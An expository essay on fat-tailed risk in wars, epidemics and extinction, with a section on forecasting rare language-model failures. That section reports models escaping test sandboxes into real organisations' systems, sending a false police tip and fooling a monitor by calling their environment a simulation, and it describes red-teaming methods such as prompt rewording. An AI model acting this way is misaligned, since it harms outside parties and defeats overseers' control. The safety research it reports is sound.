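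Whether the average is finite also depends on α. Disasters that kill ten times as many people are 10^α times rarer. If α is 1, disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people therefore add as much to the average as those that kill 1,000 to 10,000. Every higher tenfold range adds the same amount, without end, so the average is infinite. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the one before, so the average is also infinite. If α is above 1, each range adds less, and the average is finite and equals αm/(α − 1). The variance depends on the square of the size, so it is infinite unless α is above 2.

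Any real sample still has a finite average, but when α is below 1 that average tends to keep rising as more data come in. Suppose α is 0.5 and the smallest disasters kill 1,000 people. The largest of 100 disasters will typically kill about 10 million, because each has a 1 in 100 chance of killing more than that. The largest of 1,000 will typically kill about a billion, and the average will be about ten times larger than it was for 100.

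Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a United States where heights follow a power law but the average is still 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people, then a single giant who changed the average dramatically.

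### From one world war to a larger one

Clauset studied the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. A power law with an α of about 0.53 fitted the 51 wars that caused at least 7,061 battle deaths. He calculates that if the causes of war have not changed, a war at least as deadly as the Second World War should happen about once every 161 years.

With an α of 0.53, a war ten times larger is only 3.4 times rarer, because 10^0.53 is about 3.4. With an α of 1.5, it would be 32 times rarer. The table extrapolates from Clauset's 161 years using both exponents.

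| Battle deaths | Average wait if α is 0.53 | Average wait if α is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million | 161 years | 161 years |
| 166 million | 550 years | 5,100 years |
| 8 billion | 4,200 years | 1.7 million years |

The two exponents give probabilities that differ by a factor of nine for a war ten times larger than any on record, and by a factor of 400 for one that kills everybody.

### Two thousand years of conflict

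In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) examined 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 soldiers and civilians. For the 331 conflicts that killed more than 25,000, they estimated the tail exponent α at about 0.67. Taken literally, this estimate implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible in a finite population. By their figures, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time.

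They dealt with this by rescaling death tolls so that a toll equal to the world's population, H, becomes infinite. Apart from a small adjustment for the minimum size, a death toll Y becomes −H × ln(1 − Y/H). With a population of 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million becomes only 73.4 million, but a toll of 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion. They fitted a fat-tailed curve to the rescaled figures and converted the result back to actual deaths. This gave a finite average, which they call the "shadow mean" because it allows for disasters larger than any in the record. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the shadow mean was 37 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 18 million.

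Ancient death tolls are unreliable. The estimate of 13 million deaths in China's An Lushan rebellion, for example, could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb resampled their data 100,000 times, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99.5% of the samples. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few particular wars, but resampling can't correct the error if historians exaggerated the death tolls of the largest wars more than those of smaller ones.

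### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined, and that the decades since 1945 have been a "long peace" with fewer and less deadly wars. If the causes of war have weakened, the risk of a great war has fallen, and anyone making the Russian roulette argument has to take that into account.

Part of the dispute is about how to measure the size of a war. Pinker measured war deaths as a share of world population, which makes old wars look larger compared with recent ones. Clauset objects that this implies a war in Yemen should become deadlier when Canada's population grows. The share is still the right measure of one person's chance of dying in a war, but it can fall as the population grows even if wars stay as frequent and deadly as before.

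Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If these conflicts begin at random, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one, so a gap of that length is weak evidence that the danger has changed.

To test the long peace, Clauset counted large wars, which he defined as the deadliest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories in which wars began in the same years as the real ones, but each war's size was drawn at random from the historical record. 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, even though the chance that a war would be large never changed.

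He also extended the simulations into the future and found that the recent pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to become statistically significant. Even if no large war happened anywhere in that time, it would take only a few decades less.

A test that needs so much data also cannot show that nothing has changed. Clauset looked for a quiet period anywhere in each simulated history, whereas Pinker's claim concerns one particular period. If 24 large wars were scattered at random over the 181 years, there would be about a 10% chance that five or fewer fell in the last 64 years. That is mild evidence of a real decline, and it is weaker because people chose the starting date after seeing what followed.

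Other researchers have looked for a date when the pattern of battle deaths changed. According to *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), one study of wars between states found possible breaks in 1950 and 1965, and two studies of a broader set of wars found a possible break around 1950. One of those two also found possible breaks in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994, which makes the postwar break look less unusual.

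Two analyses from 2026 support the long peace. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) used an algorithm that favours breaks near dates the user thinks likely. Given 1914 and 1939, it found breaks in 1913 and 1946. The standard algorithm, which doesn't use such dates, found several additional breaks. *Pi-Change* also used a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail, and under such a model one enormous war can look like a lasting change.

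*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also finds a change in battle deaths and, at Pinker's suggestion, compares it with trends in the use of certain words. Combining the two improves the estimate of when the change happened only if attitudes to war and battle deaths changed at the same time, which is a strong assumption.

Sceptics can point to earlier mistakes, such as that of the Victorian historian Henry Buckle, who thought war was clearly becoming rarer because Britain had just had nearly forty years of peace. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes Buckle and describes a few decades of relative peace as statistically meaningless.

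Even if the decline is real, Clauset's figures suggest only that the rate of large wars has halved. As with halving the nuclear arsenals, this would delay the next great war but not prevent it unless the rate kept falling. None of these studies shows that it is still falling.

### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied their method to 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, while the average was 4.9 million. They estimated α at 0.62, and their correction for unseen disasters raised the average to 7 million. But they fitted α to only the epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, of which there were about 25. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so α might be above 1, which would make the average finite even without a population limit.

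Corral (2020) showed in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* that a log-normal distribution could explain the same data equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Its tail is much heavier than a bell curve's but eventually falls faster than any power law. Epidemics that Corral simulated from this distribution gave the same results on the fat-tail tests as the real ones. A power law fitted about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics. The power law's exponent also kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

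Even under Corral's alternative to the power law, the danger isn't negligible. Cutting his curve off at 8 billion deaths gives an average of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the recorded average. About 1 epidemic in 3,000 would reach that limit, or one every 100,000 years at the recorded frequency.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured the intensity of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 as deaths per year divided by world population. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics ended. The tail exponent for intensity was 0.71.

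They also let the frequency of epidemics change over time, since the number per year had varied ninefold. Under the conditions of 1918, an epidemic as intense as that year's influenza would recur every 91 years on average, compared with about every 400 years today.

Marani and colleagues' best-known estimate is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That estimate is for a pandemic eight times as deadly as Covid was, because they assume Covid would have been that deadly without lockdowns and other measures. They estimate that pandemics as intense as the actual one occur every 59 years on average, which gives an 82% chance over a century. They warn that diseases may emerge three times as often in the coming decades, which would raise the 38% to 76%.

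In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population now has a recurrence time of less than 12,000 years. The most intense epidemic in their data, the 1918 influenza, killed about 0.6% of humanity per year, so the estimate extrapolates to an intensity nearly a hundred times greater.

### Does the tail reach extinction?

A power law cannot hold at every size. If it did, a war that had killed 800 million people would be as likely to reach 8 billion deaths as a war that had killed 8 billion would be to reach 80 billion. No war could kill 80 billion people, because far fewer are alive, so the tail must become thinner at some point, but no recorded disaster is large enough to show where.

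Records of natural hazards often include events near the maximum possible size. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that the size of the system often limits the largest events, as when a wildfire runs out of forest. Californian earthquakes followed a power law with no visible cut-off, but tropical cyclones did have a cut-off, and a log-normal curve fitted wildfires better than a power law.

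Civil wars also seem to have a limit of this kind. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) followed battle deaths year by year in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. In each additional year, a conflict had about a 10% chance of becoming roughly twice as deadly or worse, and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly. A few such jumps in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one, which produces a fat tail. But civil wars tended to become less deadly once they were killing more than about 500 people a year.

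Simulations with that tendency reproduced the sizes of civil wars. To match the larger wars between states, Clauset and colleagues had to remove the tendency, make the first year 20 times deadlier and let the wars escalate twice as fast. They had year-by-year data on only 18 wars between states that lasted more than a year, too few to rule out a limit that affects only the very largest wars.

Statisticians can let the data determine the shape of the tail by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution. In this model, the chance that a disaster already above a high threshold exceeds it by more than w is

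(1 + ξw/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with an α of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is thin. If ξ is negative, no disaster can exceed the threshold by more than s/|ξ|. For example, if s is 0.2% of the world's population and ξ is −0.2, the worst possible disaster is 1% of the population above the threshold, so the chance of extinction is exactly zero.

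Using a generalised Pareto distribution instead of a simple power law can greatly change an estimate. Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, fitted both to the deadliest years of war since 1816. The power law gave a 0.012% chance of extinction per year, and the generalised Pareto gave zero.

But the generalised Pareto doesn't always give a lower risk. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo used annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000. The generalised Pareto gave a risk of 0.035% a year, and the power law gave practically zero. Cirillo and Taleb also used the generalised Pareto for wars and epidemics, as did Marani and colleagues for epidemics. In each case ξ was positive, which means a power-law tail.

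Grilo puts more weight on how the estimated extinction risk changes as he fits power laws to fewer of the deadliest years. Using about half of all the years, he found an annual risk of roughly 0.012%, close to an earlier estimate by Stephen Clare. Using only the 32 deadliest, he found an annual risk of about one in 111 billion. The estimate falls because deadlier years become rare much more quickly once conflict deaths exceed about 0.1% of the world's population.

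Those 32 years are weak support for such a tiny number. Records miss most deaths from the earlier centuries, so Grilo multiplied the figures for 1400 by 25 and those for 1700 by ten. He based this on estimates from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called the estimates little better than wild guesses. After the correction, the deadliest years are in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 instead of the two world wars. Many of the 32 years are therefore probably from that one war, so they are not independent evidence about the tail.

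The one in 111 billion figure also depends on the model being right. The earlier calculation for flawed safety reports applies here too. If there is even a 1% chance that Clare's estimate is right instead, the total risk is at least one in 800,000 a year, more than 100,000 times Grilo's figure.

Grilo also fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years. Their median extinction risk was zero, but it would be zero even if almost half of them gave a high risk. The average was 0.59% a year, which is hard to believe because humanity would then have had only about a 3% chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000, and no war in that period came close to killing everyone.

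We also can't learn from past wars what weapons invented since then would do. Grilo replies that weapons improved greatly between 1400 and 2000, and that the data still suggest an astronomically low risk. But nuclear weapons existed for only the last 55 of those years. Cirillo and Taleb also point out that an ancient war in Italy could not have affected people in Australia, whereas a modern war could spread across the world.

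The historical record doesn't support the frightening extrapolations any better. Clauset's exponent implies a war with 8 billion battle deaths about every 4,200 years, but the wars he studied don't show that such a war is possible. The data are good evidence of fat tails up to tens of millions of deaths. Beyond that, the estimates depend mainly on which curve the researcher chose.

### Aberrations and harbingers

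Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, argue that people read too much into extreme events. Because Taleb defines black swans partly by their extreme impact, his examples leave out equally shocking events that changed little. One such event was the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about as large as America's on September 11, 2001. Canada tightened airport security and began an investigation, while the United States went to war in Afghanistan and later Iraq. Mueller and Stewart conclude that an event's impact depends more on how people react to it than on its size.

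Mueller and Stewart also think that an outlier is more likely to be an aberration than a sign of similar events to come. After September 11, American intelligence agencies expected a more devastating second wave of attacks, which never came. Mueller and Stewart wrote in 2016 that almost no other terrorist attack had done even a tenth as much damage. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, is a clear exception. They put an American's yearly chance of being killed by a terrorist at about one in 4 million, including September 11, yet about 40% of Americans continued to worry that they or a relative would become a victim.

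This is a good reason not to expect an immediate repeat, but it is not evidence against fat tails. After 1,000 attacks, the next one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the deadliest so far. If α is 1.5, it has about a 3% chance of being even a tenth as deadly as the worst. So a fat-tailed distribution would usually produce a long run of smaller attacks.

Mueller and Stewart also reject Taleb's claim that rare shocks produce almost everything important in social life. Life expectancy, for example, has more than doubled since the nineteenth century, mostly through gradual improvements. But even when progress is gradual, harm can be concentrated in a few bad periods. In Grilo's data, the worst 22% of years account for 76% of conflict deaths, with deaths measured as a share of world population.

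They advise a modest response to an aberration. That makes sense for terrorism, because a government that does too little can do more after the next attack. It is less suitable for existential catastrophe, which would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

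## How do rare failures add up when AI systems are used billions of times?

Developers can test an AI language model as often as their budgets allow, whereas nobody can rerun history to find out how deadly a war might become. But a typical safety test puts only hundreds or thousands of queries to a model, and after release people send such models billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour so rare that it hardly ever appears in testing will then happen fairly often.

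The compounding formula applies to queries just as it does to years. The table compares a test of 1,000 queries with a day of one billion queries.

| Chance of harm per query | Chance that the test reveals it | Average harmful answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a test of 1,000 queries finds no harmful answers, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers per query. At a billion queries a day, that still allows up to 3 million harmful answers a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take 3 billion test queries with no harmful answers.

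### Forecasting the worst query

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when a small test produces no failures, these probabilities show how close the model came to one, as the burst tyres did for Concorde. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

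The chance of a harmful answer varies enormously from one query to another, and a few dangerous queries can account for most of the risk. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest are harmless. A test of 1,000 queries will probably include no dangerous ones, but 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they call the worst-query risk. Their method has four steps.

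1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of their rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line, extend it to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the result back to a probability.

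The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, in which these points lie roughly on a line.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^8 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10^4. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 1 in 100, the worst in 100,000 a probability of 1 in 10, and the worst in a million about 1 in 3. A model that almost never fails in testing would therefore fail regularly on some query after release.

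Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and their versions from before safety training, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing power, they measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer.

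The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases. The black swan argument is about this kind of mistake, since a curve fitted mainly to ordinary queries predicts the extreme ones poorly.

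The forecasts' average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. But most of the probabilities were so small that the average error was under two percentage points.

The method also worked on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues gave a model instructions for many jobs, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. But a model that picks a bad option in a quiz may not act that way in real work.

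In all these experiments, the simulated release was at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Predicting failures over a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The chance that a model produces one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because the model can give the same dangerous advice in many different words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the chance of any harmful answer, using another AI model to judge the answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74%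 of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Generating ten thousand answers per request is impractical for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers from the altered version, and correct for how much more likely the alteration made those answers. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about 500 harmful answers, whereas a thousand from the original would probably contain none. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

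They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. One rewording of a request about spreading prejudice raised a model's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. This was the most harmful of the 25 versions, so it isn't typical, but someone among millions of users may well use it by accident. A precise estimate of the risk for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk for another.

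Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of these rewordings to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split must have put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups.

### The query that nobody tested

Suppose one query in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use this example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* to show how a forecast can fail. A test of a million queries would have a 99% chance of including none of these queries, but 10 billion uses would include about 100. If the ordinary queries carry no information about the rare ones, no method can predict the failure from the ordinary queries alone.

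When the test represents later use, the forecast tends to overestimate the risk. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average, which tilts the line upward. That probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. When the test leaves out a kind of query, the forecast tends to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real prompts that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance of a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

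Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated release, use the test to forecast failures in the release, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. But training could also reduce this error by making the model fail more often in the test. In one run without protection against this, the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore block training signals that would raise a query's risk.

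In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks were so rare that a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated release of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. In a simple navigation game with traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training to play well. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of only about 3.

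These results come from models much smaller than the leading ones. More importantly, Schwarzer and Niekum's rare queries were of kinds that the model had been trained on. All three methods share this limit because they can only predict failures in the kinds of situations that developers thought to test, even with more samples or a better curve.

There might also be no smaller losses to warn of a catastrophe. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a system that causes no loss until some quantity, such as its computing power, crosses a critical level and the system jumps to a new state. If every crossing causes enormous losses, the chance of an extreme loss equals the chance of crossing. Perrier suggests that developers find such quantities and keep them well below the critical level.

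The model uses no data, and its link to fat tails depends on an extra assumption. In Perrier's working example, the jump grows with the square root of the overshoot. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to the overshoot, so a quantity that follows a bell curve produces losses with a thin tail. Still, a forecaster has no trend to extend if every score below the threshold is zero.

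### One disaster or a slow build-up

The compounding formula treats each query as a separate chance of disaster, so it leaves out smaller harms whose effects build up across queries. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, the possibility of one abrupt event that ends humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

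Kasirzadeh compares this accumulation to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 with convincing fake media, hacked household devices, constant surveillance and mass unemployment. People might cope with any one of these problems, but they make each other worse. Distrust makes it harder to respond to an attack, and unemployment makes propaganda more effective, so a modest shock can spread from one institution to the next. Society may recover temporarily from some disruptions and still become more fragile overall.

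The arithmetic differs from that of Russian roulette because damage from AI failures can accumulate and be repaired. Suppose failures do one unit of damage to society each month, repairs remove 10% of the accumulated damage, and society collapses at 12 units. The damage levels off at 10 units, so society never collapses. If repairs remove only 5% a month, the damage heads towards 20 units and passes 12 after 18 months. Luck plays no part in either case. Adding random shocks brings luck back in, but the chance of collapse each month then rises with the accumulated damage, whereas the risk in Russian roulette is the same each round if the cylinder is spun again.

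Small tests are also better suited to measuring how often accumulative harms occur, since a harm that follows one query in 100 will turn up about ten times in a test of 1,000. But they can't measure what ten million such harms a day do to a society, which depends as much on how fast the damage is repaired as on how fast it occurs. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't estimate where the critical threshold lies, so it shows a possible route to catastrophe but not that the world is on it.

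### From a failure to a catastrophe

A billion uses a day can make some failure nearly certain without making a catastrophe likely. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times a day, and one failure in 10 billion would be catastrophic. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 27,000. If developers halve the number of failures every year, the risk over all time is only about 1 in 14,000. But if the chance that a failure is catastrophic also doubles every year, because people give the models more power, the yearly risk never falls.

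An incident in 2026 shows both how correction works and what can delay it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In six of 141,006 runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

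Anthropic found a seventh run in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and reported in September that it had found no other case as serious. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The chance that a model will do harm when it meets such a situation can be much higher than either figure. When Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs.

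That 82% is probably too high for real use, because the simulation software tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that did harm described at least part of the situation as fake. Even so, the failures were rare mainly because the situation rarely came up. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution.

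The failures were recoverable, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of the simulated runs. Those rates are much lower than Mythos 5's, but the older Opus 4.7 took such actions in only 22% of runs. Anthropic warns against fine comparisons between these figures, but they don't show a steady decline.

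Correction also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and the hazard remains until then. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had detected the break-in. The seventh run took place in January and was discovered seven months later. In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions outside its cybersecurity tests, most of them much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one case a model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic discovered it only at the end of September.

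### Many copies with the same flaw

In four of the seven runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Each copy of the model made the same mistake. Unlike people, who usually make different mistakes, copies of a model share every flaw.

Suppose a million copies of an AI system are at work, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each day, and the chance that more than ten fail on the same day is about 1 in 100 million. If they all fail in response to the same trigger, the average is still one failure a day, but all million copies fail together on one day in a million and none fail on the other days. Shared flaws therefore make the total harm fat-tailed, and they make a long calm record much weaker evidence of safety.

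Running many copies of the same model also has an advantage, because a company that fixes a flaw can update every copy it runs, whereas people have to learn the lesson one by one. This helps only if the first failures are small enough to survive and common enough to notice, and a trigger shared by many copies can make the first failure the largest.

Backups also protect less when they share a flaw, as the two life-support units would if they shared a power fault. If two checkers are copies of one model, both may miss the same dangerous action. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agreement between copies can look like confirmation, so people may trust a wrong answer more because several copies made the same mistake.

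Using models from different companies as backups for each other may help less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Nobody has established that this holds elsewhere, but if it does, backups will become less independent as models improve.

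*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But it measured each error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three sensible forecasters who gave every question a 50% chance would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw.

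Anthropic's review gives a more direct example of a backup that fails along with the system it is meant to check. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, built on another Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

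## How should a risk of ruin be weighed?

Suppose a casino offers a bet on one roll of a die. If the die lands on six, the player loses all his money. Otherwise, his money doubles. Each round multiplies his money by 5/3 on average, no matter how many rounds he has already won, so a player who goes by the average should never stop.

If 1,000 people start with $1 each and play 20 rounds, about 26 will finish with just over $1 million, and the rest will have nothing. The average is about $27,000 per player, but nobody has close to that amount. With each further round, the average rises and the number of surviving players falls. A player's chance of lasting 100 rounds is about 1 in 83 million.

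A gambler can avoid this by holding some money back. If he stakes only two-thirds of his money each time, a loss leaves him with the other third, and his money typically grows by about 27% a round. But humanity can't hold anything back from a disaster that would kill everyone. Humanity also has only one history, so there are no luckier players whose winnings could offset its loss.

Even in this example, someone with only $1 could sensibly risk ruin for a few rounds. The problem arises when players judge each round separately and value the millionth dollar as highly as the first. People who value extra money less as they get richer may eventually stop taking the risk, as they do in some of Jones's models.

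### The precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply to ruin at all. Under their precautionary principle, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to public health or the environment unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on the people proposing the action.

They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. A flood does finite harm because people rebuild, but extinction lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

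"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) limits the principle to harm that is global and irreversible. It accepts ordinary cost-benefit analysis for a few nuclear power plants, because an accident does mostly local damage. It applies the principle to genetically modified crops, because they can spread, breed with wild plants and enter most of the world's food. The weak step in this argument is the inference that a crop could cause ruin because it spreads widely, since wheat also grows on most continents without threatening anyone's survival.

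Critics often say that such a rule would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a harder objection in *Precautions & nature*. He accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, which rejects scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective protection. But he finds the strong versions incoherent because they forbid the steps they require, since regulation and inaction both create risks. A Project Syndicate essay (2014) adds that nobody can prevent every unacceptable disaster, from asteroids to pandemics, regardless of cost.

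Taleb and colleagues complain that Sunstein ignores the difference between local harm and global ruin. This is a good answer to Sunstein if only one of the options could cause ruin. But suppose a system for deflecting asteroids has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing extinction through misuse, and would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from an impact. Their precautionary principle seems to forbid building the system, although going without it is a hundred times more dangerous. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing the source of a danger to adding a new intervention, but removing the asteroids would itself require an intervention.

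Treating extinction as an infinite harm doesn't help us choose, because both options then have infinite expected harm. A reader commenting on a blog post by Gelman (2015) also doubted that benefits are always bounded. If extinction does infinite harm because it lasts forever, then preventing it should count as an infinite benefit.

Society could instead choose whichever option has the lowest probability of ruin and consider other consequences only to break ties. It would then build the asteroid system, but it would also have to give up almost everything it owns for the slightest reduction in the risk of ruin. A workable rule therefore needs a threshold below which that risk does not override other concerns.

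Taleb and colleagues tacitly use a threshold themselves. They treat some classes of natural risk as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of small variations over three billion years. That record supports a very low estimate for those risks, but not an estimate of zero.

The threshold also has to account for repetition, since many actions that each fall below it can add up to a large risk. A limit on total risk would protect people better, but each action would use up part of it, so later actions would have to be safer.

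### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues argue that people who distrust climate models should want more caution, because greater uncertainty makes the worst outcomes more likely. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had already reached a similar conclusion from standard economics in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), without assuming at the start that any harm is infinite. He called his result the "dismal theorem", and it can be set out in four steps.

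1. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 2, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as valuable when it falls to a hundredth.
2. Nobody knows how far climate change will reduce consumption. Weitzman measures changes in consumption by their logarithms, so a fall to a hundredth is twice as large as a fall to a tenth. If these changes follow a bell curve with a known sigma, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is finite.
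3. But people have to estimate sigma from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the values that sigma might have turns the bell curve into a Student's t curve, which has a power-law tail.
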